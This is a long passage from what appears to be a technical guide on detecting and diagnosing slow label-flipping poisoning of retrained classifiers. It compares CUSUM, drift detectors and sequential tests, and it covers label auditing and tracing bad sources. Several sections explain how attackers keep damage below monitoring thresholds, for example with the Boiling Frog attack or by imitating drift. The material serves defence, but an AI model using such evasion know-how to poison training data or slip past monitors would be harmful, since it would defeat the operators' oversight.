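| 1,000 | 0.27 | 20% | 99% |

If a missed detection does a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm, it is worth holding one clean batch in five. But the operator would do better to pay for more trusted labels. With 8,000 trusted examples instead of 2,000, the best threshold is 0.44 points, the false alarm rate falls to about 0.3 per cent, and the check detects practically every one-point drop. But a larger trusted set reduces only the chance variation in the score. Once that variation is smaller than the differences between clean rounds, extra labels will do little to reduce false alarms.

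## Detecting slow poisoning over many rounds

The thresholds in the previous section apply to one round at a time, so an attacker can stay below them by doing a little damage in every round. Suppose someone flips slightly more labels in each batch, and a spam filter loses 0.3 points of accuracy per round. An operator who compares each score only with the last one never sees a drop that crosses the 1.13-point threshold for separate sets of 2,000 trusted emails, even though the filter loses three points over ten rounds. If the operator compares each score with the one from before the attack, the drop reaches 1.2 points in round 4 and sets off the alarm.

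Chance variation makes both results less certain. The round-by-round comparison raises an alarm in about 11 per cent of these poisoned rounds and 5 per cent of clean ones, so an alarm is weak evidence of poisoning. The comparison with the fixed baseline has about a 54 per cent chance of raising an alarm in round 4 and an 83 per cent chance in round 6.

### An early demonstration on network traffic

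In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) showed how gradual poisoning can defeat a system that is retrained every week. They targeted a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic to knock it offline. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to learn the main patterns of normal traffic in a backbone network, and flagged traffic that departed from them. Each week the operator retrained it on the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything the old detector had flagged.

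The attacker controlled one entry point to the network and added junk traffic along the route that the later flood would take. The detector then learned to treat large swings on that route as normal. Without poisoning, it missed 3.67 per cent of floods. To make it miss half of them after one week of poisoning, the attacker had to raise average traffic on the affected links by about 18 per cent.

In the gradual version, which the researchers called a Boiling Frog attack, traffic on those links grew by a fixed percentage each week. With growth of 5 per cent a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks, and with 15 per cent it missed more than 70 per cent of them. Three rises of 5 per cent compound to about 16 per cent, so the attacker added nearly as much traffic as in the one-week attack, but traffic changed little from one week to the next.

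The detector's own filtering did little to stop this, rejecting only about 5 per cent of the junk traffic at the slower growth rates. At 15 per cent growth it rejected much more at first, but after a month its rejection rate had dropped to the same level because the detector had been trained on the junk that got through.

Their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaced ordinary PCA with a version based on medians, which a minority of extreme values can't shift much. When junk traffic grew by 2 per cent a week, ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20 per cent of floods after ten weeks, while the original detector missed more than half. At faster growth rates, the attack became less successful after several weeks because ANTIDOTE rejected more and more of the junk.

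The multi-week results come from simulated traffic with no long-term trend. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real traffic, but it changed so much that the PCA detector often did badly from one week to the next even without an attack. The attacker also altered the traffic data and flipped no labels, so the percentages don't apply to a spam filter. Any check that learns what is normal from last week's data still has the same weakness, because an attacker could have poisoned that data.

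### Adding up small shortfalls

A fixed baseline helps, but comparing one score at a time with it still wastes information. Five mediocre scores in a row are stronger evidence than one, even if none of them crosses the threshold. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that dates from 1954, keeps a running total of the shortfalls:

new total = max(0, old total + baseline − score − allowance)

The operator starts with a total of zero and raises an alarm when the total reaches a set limit. The allowance is a small shortfall that the operator ignores in each round.

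Suppose the allowance is 0.25 points and the limit is 2. If accuracy drops by 0.6 points and stays there, each round adds 0.35 to the total. The total reaches 1.75 in round 5 and 2.10 in round 6, which raises an alarm, although the drop never comes near 1.13 points. In the earlier example, where the filter loses another 0.3 points every round, the total rises from 0.05 to 0.40, then 1.05, and reaches the limit of 2.00 in round 4.

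Resetting the total to zero whenever it turns negative stops good rounds from offsetting later drops. Without the reset, ten rounds with scores 0.3 points above the baseline would take the total down to −5.5. The lasting 0.6-point drop would then need 22 rounds to reach the limit instead of six.

A common rule is to set the allowance at half the smallest lasting drop the operator wants to detect quickly. A smaller allowance picks up smaller drops but lets more chance variation into the total.

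### Time to a false alarm and time to detection

Statisticians describe CUSUM by the average number of rounds until a false alarm, called the average run length, and the average number of rounds until an alarm once the score has dropped. A false alarm rate per round doesn't describe it well, because the chance of an alarm depends on the total carried over from earlier rounds. A test that treats every round separately, with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, has an average run length of 20 rounds.

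The table gives approximate averages for CUSUM with an allowance of 0.25 points, assuming the operator scores each round on 2,000 fresh trusted emails and knows that the baseline accuracy is exactly 95 per cent.

| Limit (points) | Rounds to a false alarm | Rounds to detect a lasting 0.3-point drop | Rounds to detect a lasting 0.6-point drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 43 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 410 | 20 | 6.4 |
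| 3 | 3,500 | 34 | 9.2 |

Raising the limit from 1 to 2 delays detection of the 0.6-point drop by about three rounds but makes false alarms almost ten times rarer. With weekly retraining, a limit of 2 gives one false alarm about every eight years. A single-round threshold would have to be 1.37 points to give false alarms as rarely, and it would take about 18 rounds to detect the same drop.

CUSUM is slightly slower than the single-round threshold when the damage is sudden. It detects a two-point drop after 1.7 rounds on average, while the threshold takes 1.1. An operator can run both checks but will get somewhat more false alarms.

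The same method works on the cross-validation scores of new batches. Suppose the scores of honest batches vary with a standard deviation of one point, and an attacker lowers every batch's score by 0.9 points by flipping 1 per cent of its labels. With an allowance of 0.45 points and a limit of 4, CUSUM detects this after about nine rounds on average and raises a false alarm about once in 240 rounds. A single-round threshold with the same false-alarm rate would take about 25 rounds on average.

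A high average run length doesn't rule out early false alarms. Even with an average of 410 rounds, the chance of a false alarm in the first 52 is roughly 12 per cent. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that a procedure can stop early quite often and still have a high average if it runs long enough the rest of the time. Their own procedure also limits the chance of an early false alarm. If its average run length is at least 1,000 observations, the chance of a false alarm within the first 52 is at most 5.2 per cent.

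None of this helps if the attack barely changes the monitored score. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, tested a CUSUM detector on poisoned recordings of simulated robots. The detector added up the gaps between what happened in a recording and what a trusted model predicted, with a threshold set on held-out clean recordings. In one task, it caught 40 per cent of recordings poisoned by a crude attack, with a false alarm rate of 6 per cent. When the attacker kept the changes close to the model's ordinary prediction errors, it caught 8 per cent. On a second task with the stealthier attack, the detection and false alarm rates were both 10 per cent, no better than guessing. Calibrating on clean data limited false alarms but didn't make the stealthier attack detectable.

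### DDM, Page–Hinkley and ADWIN

Software libraries include several ready-made detectors for monitoring a stream of results. Three common ones are the Drift Detection Method (DDM), the Page–Hinkley test and ADWIN (adaptive windowing). DDM and ADWIN come from research on concept drift, while Page–Hinkley comes from older statistical work on detecting a change in an average. All three respond to changes in the numbers they receive, whatever the cause.

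| Detector | What it compares | What it assumes | How to trade delay against false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDM | The error rate since monitoring began with its lowest earlier level | Errors are independent, and their rate doesn't rise unless something has changed | Alarm at more or fewer standard errors above the lowest level (usually three) |
| Page–Hinkley | Each new score with the average of all scores so far | The average so far is a good baseline | Change the allowance and the limit, as in CUSUM |
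| ADWIN | Older and newer results within a window of adjustable length | Results are independent and lie within a known range, such as 0 to 1 | Change the permitted error probability |

DDM works best on abrupt changes. Suppose a filter has made 5 per cent errors on its first 10,000 trusted emails, and the rate then rises to 5.6 per cent. DDM tracks the sum of the overall error rate and its standard error. It raises an alarm when this sum passes the lowest recorded rate plus three times the standard error at that point, which is 5.65 per cent here. The overall rate approaches 5.6 per cent but the sum stays below the threshold, so DDM raises no alarm except by chance. After 100,000 trusted emails the threshold would be lower, at 5.21 per cent, but the old results would also dilute the new ones, and DDM would need about 32,000 more emails to detect the same change.

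Page–Hinkley is a form of CUSUM with a moving baseline, which can delay or prevent detection. With the same allowance of 0.25 points, limit of 2 and lasting drop of 0.6, Page–Hinkley detects a drop that follows 50 clean rounds in its seventh round, one round later than CUSUM with a fixed baseline. If the drop follows only ten clean rounds, Page–Hinkley never detects it, because the lower scores pull down the average and the total peaks at 1.58, below the limit.

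ADWIN tries many ways of splitting its window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by too much, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. A long window suits slow changes because it can compare this month's results with last spring's. But the basic formula is cautious: with a permitted error probability of 0.05 and 10,000 results in each part, the averages must differ by about 3.8 percentage points. Common implementations use a tighter approximation. Dropping the older part makes sense for natural drift, but under poisoning the older results may be the only clean ones, so the operator should save them separately.

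An operator can't easily work out a long-run false alarm rate from these detectors' settings. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that DDM relies on heuristic thresholds. ADWIN limits the probability of a false alarm within a window, but it performs more implicit tests as the stream grows, so the chance of at least one false alarm rises. The operator can instead estimate the rate by replaying past clean rounds in order and counting the alarms.

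*Who Drifted* (2026) compared detectors on systems in which one language model grades another's answers, using 60 simulated runs on each of two datasets. A rolling test that did not correct for repeated looks at the data raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67 per cent from the other. A Page–Hinkley test with calibrated settings kept false alarms down but missed a subtle change that made the grader more lenient. A newer kind of sequential test had a false alarm rate of 3 per cent and detected between 83 and 100 per cent of the changes. That rate represents only two false alarms in 60 runs, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

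### Tests that allow unlimited looks

A weekly test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate has about a 93 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, if the rounds are independent. One way to prevent this is to limit the total chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent and divide it among all future rounds, with each round's share inversely proportional to the square of its number. The 1.13-point threshold then becomes 1.29 points in round 1, 2.36 in round 10 and 2.92 in round 52. This makes the method unsuitable for detecting slow poisoning, because the check becomes less sensitive as the damage accumulates.

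Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, found a less wasteful method. It pools the evidence from all rounds instead of testing each one afresh:

1. Measure the model's error rate on a clean reference sample, and calculate an upper bound that the true rate is unlikely to exceed.
2. Choose a tolerance, which is the increase in error that is acceptable.
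3. As new labelled examples arrive, keep updating a lower bound on the current error rate. This bound has to hold at all times at once, not only at one sample size chosen in advance.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm then stays below a chosen level, such as 5 per cent, however often the operator checks. The test also ignores changes in the data that leave accuracy intact. When Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways, only one consistently did enough harm to trigger an alarm.

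This protection makes the test slow to react to small losses. In one of their simulations, a reference sample of 1,000 examples left an uncertainty of about 2.5 points, and they set a tolerance of five points on top. An operator who cares about a one-point loss needs a much larger reference sample and a smaller tolerance. The version for changing data also reacts slowly because it tracks the average error since monitoring began. If accuracy falls by one point after 50 clean rounds, that average rises by only 0.17 points over the next ten rounds.

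Starting a new test in every round, and raising an alarm as soon as any test raises one, avoids the dilution but changes the guarantee. If each test has a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, the combination has an average run length of at least 100 rounds.

Later methods are designed to make better use of scarce labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a monitor for weekly batches that carry a few human labels and many cheap ones, for instance from another model. The human labels correct for errors in the cheap ones, and the cheap ones allow earlier detection for the same labelling budget. The threshold is fixed in advance, and the limit on false alarms holds for any number of batches, provided each has enough labels. The monitor can defend against label flipping only if the human labels come from people the attacker can't influence.

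### Betting against an unchanged stream

In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) used a program that bets imaginary money that the data have changed. It starts with a capital of 1. For each new example, it calculates the gap between the label and the model's prediction, then ranks that gap among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and no betting strategy makes money on average. An alarm set to go off when the capital reaches 100 then has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever going off.

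In one experiment, models trained to predict the quality of white wines were switched to red ones. The median detection delay was 70 red wines with a random forest, and ranged from 55 to 156 with other learners and the same measure of error. This change was abrupt and large, which makes it easier to detect than slow poisoning.

Betting has two weaknesses against slow poisoning. While nothing changes, the program gradually loses capital, which it has to win back before it can raise an alarm. After a change, the new examples join the record used for ranking and can come to look normal. This happened with the red wines in some of the wine runs, and the capital stopped growing after a while.

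CUSUM versions of the method address the first weakness by measuring how much the capital has grown since its lowest point. They guarantee an average run length instead of limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The operator has to choose between these guarantees because, as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas explain, any method with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually if no change occurs. They also prove that the original method's delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. Their version starts a new bet at every step, and its delay grows only with the logarithm of that time. In a simulation with very late changes, it detected them about 350 times faster. However, the proofs cover a single abrupt change between two stable sources, not a slow decline.

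Real data may break the assumptions even without an attacker. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed data from real forecasting systems through detectors with a guaranteed average run length. The detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold tested. The paper recommends reporting how often a detector fires on clean data and checking whether successive observations depend on one another. For most operators, a plain CUSUM with a limit based on replayed rounds is probably a better start than a detector with a guarantee whose conditions don't hold.

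Vovk and colleagues intended these tests to show when a model needs retraining. But if flipped labels caused the alarm, retraining on the latest data is what the attacker wants.

### Reusing one trusted set

The averages in the CUSUM table assume that each round's chance error is independent of the others. This assumption fails if the operator uses the same trusted emails every time, because successive filters learn from mostly the same pool and make many of the same mistakes. If chance raises the measured error in one round, it tends to raise it in the next round too.

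Suppose a new filter is as accurate as the baseline filter on email in general but happens to get 12 more of the 2,000 trusted emails wrong, a shortfall of 0.6 percentage points. If later filters repeat those mistakes, CUSUM counts the same 12 emails every round and raises a false alarm in round 6. If the errors of any two rounds have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their sum over ten rounds is about 2.3 times as large as it would be if the errors were independent.

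A baseline that is too high by chance causes a similar problem. If the operator measures the baseline once on 2,000 emails, there is about a 27 per cent chance that it is at least 0.3 points too high. Every later score on fresh emails then appears to fall short by the same amount. In the table, a constant shortfall of 0.3 points cuts the time to an alarm from 410 rounds to 20, and here every alarm it caused would be false.

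The best remedy is to verify fresh examples for every round and score both the baseline model and the new one on them. An unrepresentative sample then affects only one round. An operator who can't do this should set the limit by replaying whole sequences of past rounds with the same reused set, since shuffling the rounds or treating them as independent would make the limit too low. The sequential tests should carry over to a series of retrained models if the operator fixes each model before drawing its test examples, but not if the same examples are reused every round.

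### When to move the baseline

Slow poisoning is hard to detect with a baseline computed from recent scores, because the baseline falls along with the scores. Suppose the operator compares each new score with the average of the last ten, for which the previous section gave a threshold of 0.84 points. If the filter loses a steady amount per round, the gap between the new score and the average settles at 5.5 times that amount. An attacker who lowers the score by 0.15 points per round can stay just below the threshold indefinitely, apart from chance alarms, and lower it by 7.8 points over a year of weekly rounds.

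A fixed baseline can instead cause false alarms. If spam becomes harder to recognise and accuracy falls by 0.02 points per round without any attack, CUSUM with an allowance of 0.25 and a limit of 2 raises an alarm in round 27. A fixed baseline can also hide an attack. If the filter improves by one point and the baseline stays the same, an attacker can undo the whole improvement unnoticed.

It makes sense to keep a rolling baseline for sudden shifts and a fixed one for slow shifts, and to move the fixed one only after someone has checked the recent labels. Small label checks, like small shortfalls in performance, reveal more when added together. Suppose an attacker has raised the share of wrong labels from the usual 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent. A reviewer who holds a batch after finding four or more errors in 100 labels will notice only about 24 per cent of the time. A reviewer who checks 100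 labels from each of ten batches and objects to 16 or more errors in total will notice about 98 per cent of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 5 per cent.

Automatic resets are riskier. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which tracks topics in social media posts, keeps its baseline error fixed until a sequential test detects that the error has risen too far, and then sets a new baseline. This is reasonable when the world has really changed, but if poisoned labels caused the rise, the attacker would set off one alarm and later rounds would then be compared with a higher baseline error.

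A new model also needs a new baseline, measured on fresh data. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) replaced one language model with a smaller one in a system that aims for a miss rate of 10 per cent. The new model's miss rate was 9.9 per cent when the researchers calibrated it on fresh examples, and 16.4 per cent when they reused the old model's scores. They also showed in simulations that a single sequential test can run across 100 such updates without a reset and stay within its false alarm limit. The operator can therefore recalibrate the model without discarding the accumulated evidence.

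The operator can use an old model as the baseline instead of an old score. This model should come from the last round whose labels someone checked thoroughly, and the operator tests it beside each new one on fresh trusted emails, so that harder emails lower both scores. This comparison also becomes outdated as spam changes. After a year, the old filter might score 90 per cent and a clean new one 95, so a poisoned filter that scores 92 would still look like an improvement. The operator therefore has to replace the old model from time to time, and each replacement needs the same check of the labels. Recording how far the baseline has moved in total is also useful, because ten approved reductions of 0.3 points add up to three.

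## Finding the cause of an alarm and removing the flipped labels

An alarm shows that a score has shifted, but not why. Label flipping is only one possible cause, and the right response depends on the cause. If spam itself has changed, the operator should train the filter on the newest emails as soon as possible. But if someone has flipped the labels on those emails, training on them would make the filter worse.

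### First steps after an alarm

The operator can start like this:

1. Hold the new model and keep the old one in service.
2. Save the batch, both models, the settings and the code, along with a record of who supplied each label and when.
3. Stop adding labels from the same sources to the pool.
4. Test the possible explanations, starting with the cheapest to check.
5. Set a deadline for deciding whether to accept, repair or discard the batch.

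The deadline matters because the old model gets worse as the data change. If slow poisoning set off the alarm, the old model may already be damaged, and the operator should go back to an earlier model.

Knowing which score fell rules out some explanations. Cross-validation on the batch alone trains new models from scratch, so a low batch score cannot come from an update that made the model forget old data. A fixed trusted set contains the same examples every round, so a change in the mix of incoming emails can lower the model's score on that set only by changing what the model learns.

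| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline fault | Run an old batch through the current code, and compare the new labels with the annotators' original records | The old batch now scores badly too, or the records don't match |
| Changed class mix | Score each class separately | Each class scores as usual, but their shares have changed |
| Drift in the inputs | Compare the features and the old model's predictions with those for earlier batches | They have changed, and reviewers confirm the labels |
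| Concept drift | Have reviewers relabel a random sample by the current rules | Reviewers side with the new labels where the old model disagrees |
| Honest annotator error | Relabel a sample, then sort the wrong labels by difficulty and source | Most wrong labels are on hard examples |
| Forgetting | Score both models on old trusted examples, then repeat the update with more old data | The new model does worse on old examples, and the extra data repairs the loss |
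| Label flipping | Relabel a sample, then sort the wrong labels by source, time and direction | Many easy examples have wrong labels, often from a few sources or in one direction |

A software fault can look like an attack. If the program that joins emails to their labels is off by one row, each email gets its neighbour's label. With 30 per cent spam, about 42 per cent of the labels would be wrong. Comparing a few dozen labels with the annotators' original records would reveal the mismatch. An intruder who edited the labels after the annotators had finished would also cause a mismatch, so the operator should check the access logs before blaming the software.

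A change in the class mix can lower a score even if the labels and the model are fine. Suppose a filter correctly classifies 98 per cent of legitimate emails and 88 per cent of spam. With 30 per cent spam, its overall score is 95 per cent. If the share of spam rises to 60 per cent, the score falls to 92 per cent, although the filter is as good as before on each class.

Flipping labels can also change the recorded class mix. Suppose a batch of 10,000 emails includes 3,000 spam emails, and someone marks 600 of those "not spam". The recorded share of spam falls from 30 to 24 per cent. If the filter's predictions stay the same, the change in mix alone should raise the score slightly, to 95.6 per cent. But the score falls to 90.4 per cent, because the predictions now match only 91 per cent of the "not spam" labels, down from 98.

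The old model's predictions are a useful check on the inputs because flipping the new labels can't affect them. If the old model classifies the usual share of a batch as spam and the features look normal, but the cross-validation score has fallen by ten points, the problem is probably in the labels or in what they mean. Unusual inputs don't rule out an attack, because a spammer can send a new kind of email and also mislabel it.

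To tell concept drift from wrong labels, reviewers have to label the examples again without seeing the recorded labels. The operator should mix in examples from earlier batches so that reviewers don't know which ones are suspect. Reviewers also need the current labeling rules, because a reviewer who still counts newsletters as spam after the policy has changed would make the change look like an attack.

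Distinguishing careless annotators from attackers is harder. Honest mistakes tend to involve borderline emails such as aggressive marketing, while random flips affect obvious scams as often as borderline emails. But an annotator who clicks at random to finish sooner also mislabels obvious scams. The repair is the same either way, so the operator can fix the labels first and decide later whether to retrain the annotator or block the account.

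### How many labels to check

The number of labels a reviewer must check depends on what share are wrong. If honest labels contained no errors, a single wrong label would confirm a problem. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, the reviewer would need to check about 3/*r* labels, where *r* is the share flipped. If 5 per cent were flipped, that would be about 60 labels.

Honest annotators also make mistakes, so the reviewer has to show that the error rate is higher than usual. The table assumes a normal error rate of 1 per cent. It gives the smallest random sample that detects a higher rate at least 90 per cent of the time, with a false alarm rate of at most 5 per cent.

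| Wrong labels in the batch | Labels to check | Errors that confirm a problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | about 1,240 | 19 or more |
| 3% | 390 | 8 or more |
| 5% | 132 | 4 or more |
| 10% | 52 | 3 or more |
| 20% | 18 | 2 or more |

These numbers are almost the same for a batch of 10,000 as for a batch of a million. Measuring the error rate requires checking more labels than confirming that it is too high. To estimate a rate of about 20 per cent to within five percentage points, a reviewer needs to check roughly 250 labels. Estimating a rate of about 5 per cent to within two percentage points requires roughly 460.

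A reviewer can also use the sample to test whether flipping explains the whole fall in the score. Suppose the cross-validation score has dropped from 95 to 86 per cent, which corresponds to flipping 10 per cent of the labels under the formula for random flips. If 10 per cent of the batch's labels are wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 will find fewer than five errors only about 2 per cent of the time. Finding only one or two would therefore be strong evidence that most of the fall has another cause.

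All this assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. The reviewers in Zeng and colleagues' study wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of clean photographs and missed about 8 per cent of those with flipped labels. With such reviewers, telling a 5 per cent error rate from a 1 per cent one would take nearly 800 labels instead of 132. A second reviewer who settled every disputed label would reduce that number and would need to check only about one label in ten.

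### An honest shift in hospital data

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) give an example of a genuine change, using records of 143,049 patients from seven hospitals in Toronto. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018, then simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020, which included the first wave of COVID-19.

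Their monitoring needed no labels from new patients. They ran the model on earlier and current patients and used a statistical test to compare the two sets of predictions. For continuous monitoring, they repeated this daily on the latest 14 days of data. At one hospital, they traced two shifts to changes in the number of certain blood tests it carried out. One of these shifts considerably reduced the model's accuracy for patients with nervous-system diseases. They found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive heart test.

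The test found no shift over the pandemic period as a whole, but it found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's initial lockdown. An operator looking for the cause of an alarm should therefore examine short periods as well as long averages.

In this case, retraining on recent data was the right response. Updating the model when the test detected a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals or leaving it unchanged during the pandemic. Training on the previous 60 days of data worked best. Training the model for longer made it forget older patterns and overfit the recent data, so a poorly tuned update can cause another alarm.

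Subasri and colleagues report that updating the model raised its area under the curve by 0.44 compared with leaving it unchanged. This area is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Since it can't exceed 1, the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, hardly better than guessing. The same model scored around 0.8 for most disease groups in other tests, so the 0.44 may be a misprint.

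An innocent explanation is convincing here because the inputs changed, hospital records showed why, and the labels recorded deaths, which are hard to falsify on a large scale. Reports from anonymous users would be much weaker evidence. The label-free test would miss label flipping in a new batch because it doesn't use the labels, but an operator could run it alongside the cross-validation check. If the cross-validation score falls and the label-free test finds nothing, the labels are the most likely cause.

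### Why an attack can look like real change

Human review is important because the data may not contain enough information to identify an attack. Hu and Duan proved such a limit for attackers who poison a fixed share of all rounds in a consistent direction. Their result applies to regularisation-based continual learning, in which each update balances fitting the new batch against staying close to the previous model.

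A formula shows why the limit holds in their simple case, where the model learns a single number and the attacker adds the same amount, Δ, to every label. Each update gives some weight to the old model and the rest to the new batch. If *C* is the product of the weights given to the old model in every round so far, then

expected error = Δ + *C* × (initial error − Δ)

A *C* near zero leaves an error of Δ, and a *C* near one leaves the initial error, so the operator can't solve the problem by choosing better weights. If the correct number is 10 and the attacker adds 5, the labels are the same as honest labels for a correct number of 15.

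The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that every attack on a fixed share of rounds will succeed. The limit also applies only to methods that learn from the batches alone, and a reviewer who can recognise a scam has information that those methods don't use.

The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. In a simplified linear model, Hu and Duan show that the error shrinks towards zero even when the attacker can alter every batch, as long as the changes are limited in size and average to zero. For the same reason, annotators who err equally in both directions usually do less lasting harm than an attacker who always flips labels in the same direction.

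### Telling an attack from a recovery

Even when attacks are rare, a large update can come from a poisoned batch or from a clean one that corrects earlier damage. Hu and Duan call this the attribution dilemma.

Suppose the model is again a single number whose correct value is 10, and each update moves it halfway towards the value that fits the new batch. If earlier poisoning has raised the model to 16, two clean batches bring it to 13 and then 11.5. If the model starts at 10, a clean batch leaves it there, and a poisoned batch whose fitted value is 16 then moves it to 13. The model moves by 3 in both sequences, but only the second includes a new attack.

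Hu and Duan's detector, which they call task-to-task verification, resolves this by cancelling out the model's earlier position. In the example, the operator can double the latest move and subtract the one before, which gives the difference between the values that fit the two batches, wherever the model started. The recovering model moved by −3 and then −1.5, so the result is 2 × (−1.5) − (−3) = 0. The newly poisoned model moved by 0 and then 3, so the result is 2 × 3 − 0 = 6.

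A high score shows that the two batches disagree, but not which one is bad. The published algorithm therefore discards both updates and restores the model from two rounds earlier. This usually loses a clean batch for every poisoned one. The algorithm keeps only the three most recent models and some associated data, so the storage it needs doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

The theoretical version calculates the threshold instead of using the rule of thumb of 2.5 times the recent average. The threshold is set so that, with a chosen probability such as 95 per cent, no pair of clean batches will exceed it in any round. For linear models that predict numbers, Hu and Duan prove that the remaining error is then at most proportional to *K*²/(ε*T*), where *K* is the number of poisoned rounds, *T* is the total number of rounds and ε is the permitted chance of a false alarm.

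The formula follows from how much an undetected attack can do. The threshold grows with the square root of *T*, so an attacker can shift a batch by an amount proportional to √*T* without detection. Each batch has only about 1/*T* of the influence on the final model, so one attack moves the model by about 1/√*T*, and *K* attacks that all push the same way move it by about *K*/√*T*. The error is a squared distance, so these attacks add about *K*²/*T* to it. If the attacker poisons one round in ten, *K*²/*T* grows with every round and the guarantee becomes worthless.

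In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the check caught all ten attacks on the features, and accuracy after discarding the suspect updates stayed close to that of a model trained without attacks. Hu and Duan also tested a replay method that mixed stored clean examples into each update. Replay withstood these occasional attacks better than a regularised model without the check, but did worse than regularised models when the attacker altered every round.

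The check can't distinguish an attack from concept drift. If the correct value in the example really rises from 10 to 16, the first batch after the change also produces a score of 6. Once two successive batches both fit 16, the score returns to zero, whether the change is real or caused by poisoning. The response to an alarm should therefore include inspecting the labels as well as rolling back the model.

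### Drift detectors under attack

Many systems that learn from data streams adapt to drift automatically. When a drift detector such as DDM detects a small change, the system starts storing recent examples. If the change grows, the system trains a new model on those examples and replaces the old one. An attacker who can imitate drift can get the system to discard a good model and train a new one on poisoned data.

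*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes two further dangers. During real drift, an attacker can slow the model's adaptation by supplying examples that contradict the change. And where experts label only the examples that seem most informative, an attacker can use up the labelling budget by supplying many strange ones, even if the experts recognise every fake.

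Korycki and Krawczyk tested five standard drift detectors and one of their own on twelve data streams, six artificial and six real. In one experiment, they gave wrong labels to between 5 and 25 per cent of the examples, chosen at random. With up to 10 per cent flipped, the models paired with the standard detectors still performed acceptably. At higher rates, many came close to random guessing. Their own detector prevented any sharp fall in accuracy, even with 25 per cent of the labels flipped.

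The detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent examples and their labels. When drift changes the data, the reconstructions get worse. To limit the influence of poisoning, the network gives extreme examples less weight during training and can ignore inputs that look corrupted. This works best if the poisoned examples are a minority and differ from the rest. Korycki and Krawczyk consider it highly unlikely that a stream would contain as many poisoned examples as valid ones, but an intruder with access to a labelling feed could alter most of a batch.

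Attackers can also try to keep a drift detector from selecting their examples for review. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a system in which analysts inspect only the programs that differ most from the training data. Most of its tests assume that analysts can inspect 500 programs, which is about 8 per cent of the new programs in one of its two collections. An attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the malware and the malware is not among the 500 programs inspected.

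Their poisoning attack added a hidden pattern to harmless programs rather than flipping labels. Analysts correctly labelled these programs harmless, which was meant to teach the classifier to accept malware with the same pattern. On the classifier alone, this worked for 74 to 100 per cent of the malware, depending partly on how large a change the attacker could make. With a drift detector in place, adding more poisoned programs sometimes made the attack less successful, because the detector's network had to tell more of them apart, which moved them further from typical harmless software.

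This protection is unreliable. In one test, increasing the number of poisoned programs from 100 to 1,000 doubled the average distance from typical harmless software with a small network, but slightly reduced it with a larger one. Operators should review a random sample as well as the examples a detector selects, because an attacker can't keep poisoned examples out of a random sample.

### Finding the source of the wrong labels

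Once reviewers confirm that too many labels are wrong, the operator needs to find the remaining wrong labels. Sorting the cross-validation results by source takes almost no extra computation, because the predictions already exist.

Suppose 20 annotators have each labelled 500 emails, and the batch score has fallen from 95 to 92 per cent. The formula for random flips gives about 333 wrong labels. If the errors are spread evenly, each annotator's emails will score about 92 per cent, give or take a point or two. If one annotator made all of them, that person's emails will score about 35 per cent and everyone else's will stay near 95.

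If the model has learned some of the flips, its predictions may match the wrong labels. The operator can then use Baracaldo and colleagues' method, which trains the model with and without each source's data and compares the results on trusted examples. With 20 annotators, this takes 21 training runs. It can fail if two annotators mislabel the same kind of email, because the model can still learn the mistake from one when the operator leaves out the other. Leaving out pairs or larger groups helps, as does adding each source separately to data that reviewers have checked.

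Spammers may also spread their clicks over thousands of accounts, so no single account supplies enough labels to stand out. The operator can group the labels by something the accounts have in common, such as creation date, network address or the senders they vouch for. Honest users can share these traits too, so reviewers should check a sample of labels from each suspicious group before the operator removes the group.

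The old model can help find individual wrong labels, because it hasn't yet trained on the new batch. Suppose the batch has 10,000 emails, 200 of them with randomly flipped labels, and the old model is right 95 per cent of the time. Its predictions will differ from about 190 of the flipped labels and 490 of the correct ones. A reviewer who checked those 680 emails would find 95 per cent of the flips, compared with about 14 flips in 680 emails chosen at random.

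This also works when an attacker mislabels every delivery scam in the batch, provided the old model recognises such scams and earlier batches were clean. It doesn't replace the random sample, which gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate and can reveal wrong labels that match the old model's predictions.

Sometimes the first sign of poisoning is a single mistake, such as a scam that reached a customer's inbox. *Poison Forensics* (2021) describes how to trace a misclassified example back to the training data responsible for it. The operator can then remove the bad examples, but needs a record of where the data came from to find out who supplied them.

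### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

If the batch contains too many wrong labels for people to correct, software can correct some of them. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposed giving each training example the most common label among its nearest neighbours, provided the share of neighbours with that label reaches a set level.

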